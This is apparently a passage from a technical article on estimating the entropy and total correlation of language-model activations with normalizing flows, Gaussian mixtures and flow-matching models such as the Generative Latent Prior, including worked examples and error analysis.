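The pairwise KSG estimates cannot determine how much dependence remains either, because all 55 pairs of the 11 blocks could be independent while larger groups are dependent, as with the two coin flips and their XOR. Estimating the dependence among all 11 blocks together again requires the joint entropy.

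If a rotation lowers the sum of the marginal entropies by 300 nats, it also lowers the total correlation by 300 nats, but the remaining total correlation could be 5 nats or 5,000.

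## Density models trained on activations

A density model assigns a probability density q(x) to every possible activation x. The average of −ln q(x) over held-out activations estimates the joint entropy, which can't be found by comparing two rotations. Rotation doesn't change this entropy, so one good model per layer would be enough to calculate the total correlation along any set of axes.

A density must integrate to 1 over all possible activations. An ordinary network can output a positive number for each activation, but turning those numbers into a density would require computing an integral over thousands of dimensions. Normalizing flows, mixtures of Gaussians and flow-matching models avoid this integral because their densities integrate to 1 by construction.

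### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns a noise vector z, usually standard Gaussian, into an activation x = f(z). *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026), which applies a flow to particle collisions, gives the density by a change of variables:

ln q(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det ∂f⁻¹/∂x|, with z = f⁻¹(x).

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the noise vector that produces x. The second measures how much the inverse map stretches volume around x.

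For the two Gaussians with correlation 0.8, a suitable map is x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The inverse map divides by 0.6, so the log determinant of its Jacobian is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511 at every point. The noise z has an entropy of 2.838 nats, so x has an entropy of 2.838 − 0.511 = 2.327 nats, as before.

In 2,048 dimensions, computing a general determinant takes billions of operations for every activation. Real-NVP, a common type of flow, avoids this computation by using coupling layers. Each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the others, as the map above does with x₁. The log determinant is then the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Later layers change different coordinates, so the network can represent complicated dependence between coordinates.

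Flows have difficulty modeling separate clusters because a continuous, invertible map cannot split a single Gaussian into disconnected pieces. The modeled clusters therefore remain connected by thin regions of probability.

### Learned mixtures of Gaussians

Mixtures of Gaussians represent clusters more naturally. The traditional version, a kernel density estimate, centres one Gaussian of fixed width on each sample. Pichler, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks*, introduced KNIFE, which learns every part of the mixture:

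q(x) = Σ_m u_m N(x; b_m, A_m).

Here N is the Gaussian density, and u_m, b_m and A_m are the weight, centre and covariance matrix of component m. Gradient descent adjusts all three to reduce the average of −ln q(x), which is also the entropy estimate.

They tested KNIFE on independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The true entropy is 14.2 nats in 10 dimensions and 90.8 nats in 64.

| Model | Mean error, 10 dimensions | Mean error, 64 dimensions |
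|---|---|---|
| KNIFE | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Mixture with fixed centres | 0.73 | 9.89 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.84 | 3.32 |

A single Gaussian can match these data exactly, so its error of 3.32 nats comes from training and sampling. KNIFE's error in 64 dimensions is 0.044 nats per coordinate. At the same rate, the error would be 90 nats in 2,048 dimensions, even though these data are about as simple as possible.

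Full covariance matrices also require many parameters. Each one has about 2.1 million distinct entries in 2,048 dimensions, so a mixture of 1,000 components needs over two billion. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use fewer by restricting each covariance matrix to the form WWᵀ + Ψ, where W has only ten columns and Ψ is a diagonal matrix shared by all components. They trained mixtures with up to 32,000 components on 100 million residual-stream activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

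Some components covered a single word in various contexts, such as "in", while others covered broad topics such as films. This is further evidence that the joint distribution is not Gaussian. Shafran and colleagues use the mixtures to find interpretable regions and to steer the models' output. The mixtures' training loss is the average of −ln q(x), so its value on held-out activations also directly estimates an upper bound on the entropy.

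### Flow matching

Flow matching, a form of diffusion modelling, starts by mixing a real activation x with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)x + tε.

The mixed vector z = (1 − t)x + tε is the activation x at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. As t increases, z moves along a straight line with velocity ε − x. A network u(z, t) learns to predict this velocity by minimizing the squared error. Lines from many different activations pass close to the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Following that velocity from noise at t = 1 back to t = 0 produces a new activation.

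*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a density model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on activations from Llama models. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar network that also takes a text description as input, so users can steer a language model with words.

Training doesn't require a density, but *FlowGuard* (2026) points out that one can calculate it afterwards by integrating along the path. With time running from data to noise, the formula is

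ln q(x) = ln N(z₁) + ∫₀¹ div u(z_t, t) dt,

where z₁ is the noise vector reached by following the learned velocity from x. The divergence, div u, is the sum of the derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂zᵢ over all coordinates. It measures how fast the flow expands volume. *DoFlow* (2025) uses the same sign in a model for forecasting time series, while FlowGuard runs time from noise to data and therefore subtracts the integral.

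The two Gaussians again provide a check. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the divergence of the ideal flow integrates to −½ ln λ. The variances 1.8 and 0.2 therefore contribute −0.294 and 0.805 nats. Their sum is 0.511 nats, the same as the log determinant of the normalizing flow.

### The cost of the divergence

The divergence of u is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of J, the matrix of u's partial derivatives. Each pass of automatic differentiation gives the product of J with one vector, so computing the exact trace in 2,048 dimensions takes 2,048 passes at every step of the integral.

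The largest GLP for the smaller Llama model has 3.3 billion parameters. If each pass takes as many operations as running the network once, about 6.6 billion, an integral with 100 steps takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per activation. Doing this for 10,000 activations takes about two-thirds of the compute used to train the GLP.

Estimating the trace with random vectors takes much less compute. If every entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of vᵀJv is exactly the trace of J. With one random vector per activation, each step needs one derivative pass, which reduces the compute for 10,000 activations to less than a thousandth of the training compute.

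The result is noisy, however. If we use the same v throughout the integral for the two Gaussians, v = (1, 1) gives −0.59 nats and v = (1, −1) gives 1.61 nats. Their average is the correct 0.511 nats, but each is off by 1.10 nats.

For a d-dimensional Gaussian whose principal directions have no special relation to the axes, the standard deviation of this noise is about s√(d/2), where s is the standard deviation of ln λ across directions. With d = 2,048 and s = 2, it is 64 nats per activation. The value of −ln q(x) itself has a standard deviation of about 32 nats across activations. Averaging over 10,000 activations with independent random vectors reduces the combined standard error to about 0.7 nats. Random traces are therefore accurate enough to estimate the entropy, but not the log density of a single activation.

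The integral also needs enough time steps to converge. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 contributes 6.9 nats to the integral, of which 2.3 nats come from t below 0.01. Steps of 0.01 would miss much of those 2.3 nats. If the integral has not converged, the result does not correspond to a valid density and can be too high or too low.

Starting the integral at t = 0.01 avoids the steepest part and gives the density of activations that contain 1% noise. It also avoids the problem that exact activations have no density.

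### Which way the error goes

The cross-entropy of a density model q is never below the true entropy, and the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

average of −ln q(x) = h(X) + KL(p‖q),

where p is the true density. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the exact marginal entropies gives

Σ h(Xᵢ) − cross-entropy = TC − KL(p‖q).

The estimated total correlation is therefore too low in expectation, by exactly the model's divergence from the truth. This holds only for held-out activations.

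If separate models qᵢ also supply the marginals, each marginal entropy becomes too high, and the estimate changes to

TC − KL(p‖q) + Σ KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ).

The sign of the error is now unknown. The two Gaussians can give an estimate on either side of the true value:

| Joint model | Marginal models | Estimated total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0.511 |
| Correlation 0.7 instead of 0.8 | Exact | 0.474 |
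| Correlation 0.7 instead of 0.8 | Standard deviations 30% too large | 0.590 |

Integrating a model's joint density over Y usually doesn't give the density that a separately trained model assigns to X. Foresti and colleagues describe this mismatch as a significant source of bias in mutual information estimates. If the marginals come from the joint model itself, the error in the mutual information is at most KL(p‖q) in either direction.

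This guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, because each marginal divergence can be as large as the joint one. With n parts, the estimate can be too high by up to (n − 1) KL(p‖q). For single coordinates, it is safer to estimate the marginal entropies directly from samples, since a million activations are enough to make the error small.

With a flow-matching model, a full measurement would work as follows:

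1. Take held-out activations and mix in noise at a chosen level, such as t = 0.01.
2. Integrate the divergence from that level to t = 1 with random vectors, and average −ln q to get an upper bound on the joint entropy.
3. Estimate the entropy of each noisy coordinate separately and add them up.
4. Subtract the upper bound from this sum to get a lower bound on the total correlation, apart from numerical and sampling error.

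Small errors add up in the second step. If the model's cross-entropy is too high by 0.01 nats per coordinate, the estimated total correlation of 2,048 coordinates is about 20 nats too low. This hardly matters if the true value is 2,000 nats, but if the true value is 20 nats, the estimate could be near zero. No sample can rule out that a better model would lower the cross-entropy much further.

Comparing entropy between layers is less reliable than bounding it for one layer. If the cross-entropy is 50 nats lower at layer 10 than at layer 5, the entropy may be lower there, or the density model may fit layer 10 better. But when different density models are compared on the same activations, the one with the lower held-out cross-entropy is closer to the true distribution and gives the tighter bound, whether it is a flow, a mixture or a single Gaussian.

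### The Generative Latent Prior

Luo and colleagues published the GLP in February 2026. They ran web documents of up to 2,048 tokens through Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and recorded one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of each. They left out the special token at the start of each document, which removes one source of massive activations. Storing a billion 2,048-dimensional vectors in 16-bit format would take about 4 terabytes, so they generated the activations during training, held them in a fixed-size buffer and discarded them after use.

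The GLP is a stack of feed-forward blocks without attention, because it models the activation at one position at a time. Its internal width is twice that of the activation, which was essential for good samples. Before training, each coordinate is shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. This changes the joint entropy by a known constant and leaves the total correlation unchanged. Each model was trained on every activation once, and the longest run took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU.

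Luo and colleagues assessed the samples by measuring the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones (lower is better). Two sets of real activations differ slightly by chance, so the floor is 0.22 for the smaller Llama model and 2.60 for the larger one. They also measured the distance for sparse autoencoders, which had the easier task of reconstructing real activations.

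| Llama model | Model of its activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance | Distance divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.1 billion | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| 1B | GLP, 3 blocks | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| 1B | GLP, 6 blocks | 0.9 billion | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 1B | GLP, 12 blocks | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 1B | GLP, 24 blocks | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| 8B | Sparse autoencoder | 1.0 billion | 6.91 | 2.7 |
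| 8B | GLP, 6 blocks | 3.4 billion | 5.93 | 2.3 |

Even the best Fréchet distances between generated and real activations are more than twice the floor, although Luo and colleagues call the two nearly indistinguishable. The two sets overlap after about 20 sampling steps in a plot of the two directions with the most variance.

They also tested how the GLP's output affects the language model itself. They mixed each activation of the 8-billion-parameter model with an equal share of noise, used the GLP to remove the noise over 20 steps, and put the result back into the model. This raised its loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead. The GLP therefore restores most of what the later layers use. The test barely measures differences that those layers ignore, although such differences count fully towards the entropy.

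The GLP's training loss fell predictably with compute. For C operations, Luo and colleagues fitted

loss = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169).

The largest model used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. The gap between that loss and 0.52 halves with every 60-fold increase in compute, so halving it once would take nearly a year on the same GPU.

Results in practical uses improved as the loss fell. The GLP can move an edited activation back towards the real distribution, which made steered text more fluent. Single GLP neurons also identified concepts better than the language model's own neurons, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.79 on 113 classification tasks for the smaller Llama model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

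### What the Fréchet distance leaves out

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, note that the Fréchet distance compares two sets only by their means and covariances. Its formula is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of each set. A single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training activations would therefore score close to the floor, better than any GLP, while missing all non-Gaussian structure, such as signs that obey XOR.

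The Fréchet distance also gives little weight to directions with low variance, so it can be small even when the entropy estimate is very poor. Suppose 1,000 directions have a true standard deviation of 0.001, but the model's samples have a standard deviation of 0.002 in each. Each direction adds only 0.000001 to the Fréchet distance, or 0.001 in total, but adds ln 2 nats to the entropy of the generated distribution, which makes it 693 nats too high.

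### Why the loss floor is not an entropy

The value 0.52 is an estimate of the lowest loss achievable with any amount of compute. It is a mean squared error per coordinate; always predicting zero would give about 2. The minimum is above zero because different combinations of activation and noise can produce the same noisy vector.

For a Gaussian, the lowest possible loss is π/2 times the average standard deviation of the principal directions, while the entropy depends on the average logarithm of those standard deviations. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations 0.5 and 0.5 has the same lowest loss as one with 0.9 and 0.1, but its entropy is 1.02 nats higher.

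The difference is much larger in 2,048 dimensions. Consider two Gaussians whose coordinates all have variance 1, as the GLP's inputs do:

| Standard deviations of principal directions | Lowest possible loss | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 39 directions at 7.1, the rest at 0.2 | 0.52 | about 3,160 nats |
| 116 directions at 4.2, the rest at 0.1 | 0.52 | about 4,280 nats |

A floor of 0.52 is compatible with both, so it doesn't determine the total correlation.

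The same squared errors would give an entropy bound if we weighted them differently. Let ℓ(t) be the average squared error per coordinate at noise level t. The training loss weights all levels equally. A standard identity between information and denoising error gives

I(X; z_s) ≤ d ∫ₛ¹ ℓ(t) · (1 − t)/t dt,

where z_s is the activation with noise at level s and d is the number of dimensions. The two sides are equal for a perfect network. Adding the entropy of the noise gives an upper bound on the joint entropy of the noisy activation. This method needs only the network's ordinary outputs on held-out activations, so it avoids the divergence altogether.

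The weight (1 − t)/t is 1 at t = 0.5 and 99 at t = 0.01, so even small errors in ℓ(t) at low noise can change the bound substantially. If ℓ(t) is too high by 0.001 at every level from 0.01 to 1, the bound for 2,048 dimensions is 7.4 nats too high. If 0.52 is the lowest possible loss, the largest GLP's loss is too high by about 0.24. Spread evenly over the noise levels, this excess would make the entropy bound about 1,800 nats too high and the total correlation too low by the same amount. The excess may lie mostly at high noise, where it would affect the bound less. Checking this would require the loss at each noise level, not just the average.

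### Likelihoods in the GLP paper and its follow-ups

The main text of the GLP paper reports no log density for activations. Its appendix scores the fluency of steered text by the log-likelihood the language model assigns to the words.

Hinjos and Urcelay applied the method to ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and published their results in November 2026. They also judged their models by the diffusion loss and the Fréchet distance. Their best model for the small version of ESM-2 reached a loss of 0.835 and a distance 2.4 times the floor. Its loss fell more slowly with compute than the GLP's, with an exponent of 0.056 compared with 0.169. They chose not to estimate a floor for the loss because their range of compute was too narrow. The GLP's estimate of 0.52 is also an extrapolation, so it is uncertain too.

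Exact likelihoods would be practical to compute for this small model. It has 80 million parameters and models 320-dimensional activations, so computing the divergence exactly takes 320 passes per step. With 100 steps, computing the log densities of 10,000 activations would take about a fifth as much compute as training. The results would show how much noise and error are added by random trace estimates, which take less compute.

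Hinjos and Urcelay also used the loss to detect unnatural activations. The loss was 0.869 on real activations, 1.743 after strong steering, and 0.944 after their model corrected the steered activations. Log density would be a less reliable detector, because generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to their training images, as FlowGuard notes. This problem doesn't affect entropy estimates, which average log density only over real activations.

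*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) predicts the distribution of a language model's average activation over an answer before the model writes the first token. The paper compares a Gaussian whose mean depends on the prompt with a flow-matching model, both trained on 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. It evaluates them with the energy score, which uses distances between samples and rewards forecasts that are close to the real answers and suitably spread out. The Gaussian scored slightly better on new prompts from the same source (0.0669 compared with 0.0675, where lower is better), but the flow-matching model scored better on prompts from two other sources.

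Both models spread their forecasts too widely. On the original source, the flow's variance was 1.3 times the observed variance and the Gaussian's was 1.5 times. If a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian model had 1.3 times the true variance in every direction, its entropy would be 537 nats too high, but its cross-entropy on real data would be only 65 nats too high. This is a good reason to evaluate a model's density on real activations instead of calculating the entropy of its samples.

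### Total correlation from a model's own conditionals

Total correlation is easier to measure when a model already provides the probabilities. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov et al., 2026) estimates it for the tokens that a diffusion language model fills in at the same time. Suppose two blanks should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A model that fills them in independently writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. The total correlation of the two blanks is 1 bit, which is the information lost by filling them in independently.

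For a block of four blanks, their estimator works as follows:

1. Run the model once and add up the entropies of its predictions for the separate blanks.
2. Choose a random order. For the first blank, record the exact entropy of the model's prediction, draw a token from that prediction and write it in.
3. Repeat for each remaining blank, with the earlier tokens now visible. By the chain rule, the recorded entropies add up to an estimate of the joint entropy.
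4. Average over 64 random orders, and subtract the result from the sum in step 1.

On artificial tasks with known answers, the estimates were accurate to within 0.0087 bits. For the base version of LLaDA, an open diffusion language model, the average total correlation of a block was 1.78 bits when the text on both sides was visible and 5.47 bits when everything after the block was hidden. Asadov and colleagues needed no second model because they were measuring a quantity that depends on the probabilities LLaDA itself assigns.

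The model's predictions may still not be consistent with a single joint distribution. Suppose it fills in two bits, and whichever it fills in first is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When it goes from left to right, the bits agree 90% of the time, but when it goes from right to left, they differ 90% of the time. Each order gives a total correlation of 0.53 bits, but choosing between the orders with equal probability produces independent bits, which have a total correlation of zero.

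Asadov and colleagues found that such inconsistency matters in practice. They compared their estimate with the actual information lost by filling in the blanks independently, averaged over orders. For ordinary prose, the estimate was typically too low by 0.4 to 1.1 bits for two base models and by about 5 bits for one model trained to follow instructions. Some estimates were negative, which a true total correlation cannot be. When they deliberately read the output for the wrong position, the median fell below −4 bits, so a strongly negative value can also be a sign of a programming error.

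Activations lack most of the properties this method relies on. A language model outputs a probability for every possible token, but it computes an activation's coordinates directly from the text, without outputting the probability of one coordinate given the others. Tokens also come from a finite list, so the entropy of each prediction is an exact sum, while the entropy of a continuous coordinate depends on the noise or rounding. Finally, an activation has 2,048 coordinates or more, compared with four tokens in a block.

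The language model's token probabilities give an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and therefore on the exact entropy of an activation, but they contain no information about how the activation's coordinates depend on one another at a given resolution.

Another network could supply the missing conditionals if it were trained to predict the distribution of each rounded coordinate from the ones before it, in a fixed order. Because the order is fixed, the predictions form a valid joint distribution, so their total loss, averaged over held-out activations, would be an upper bound on the joint entropy. But the network would have to learn 2,048 conditional distributions, and their errors would add up.
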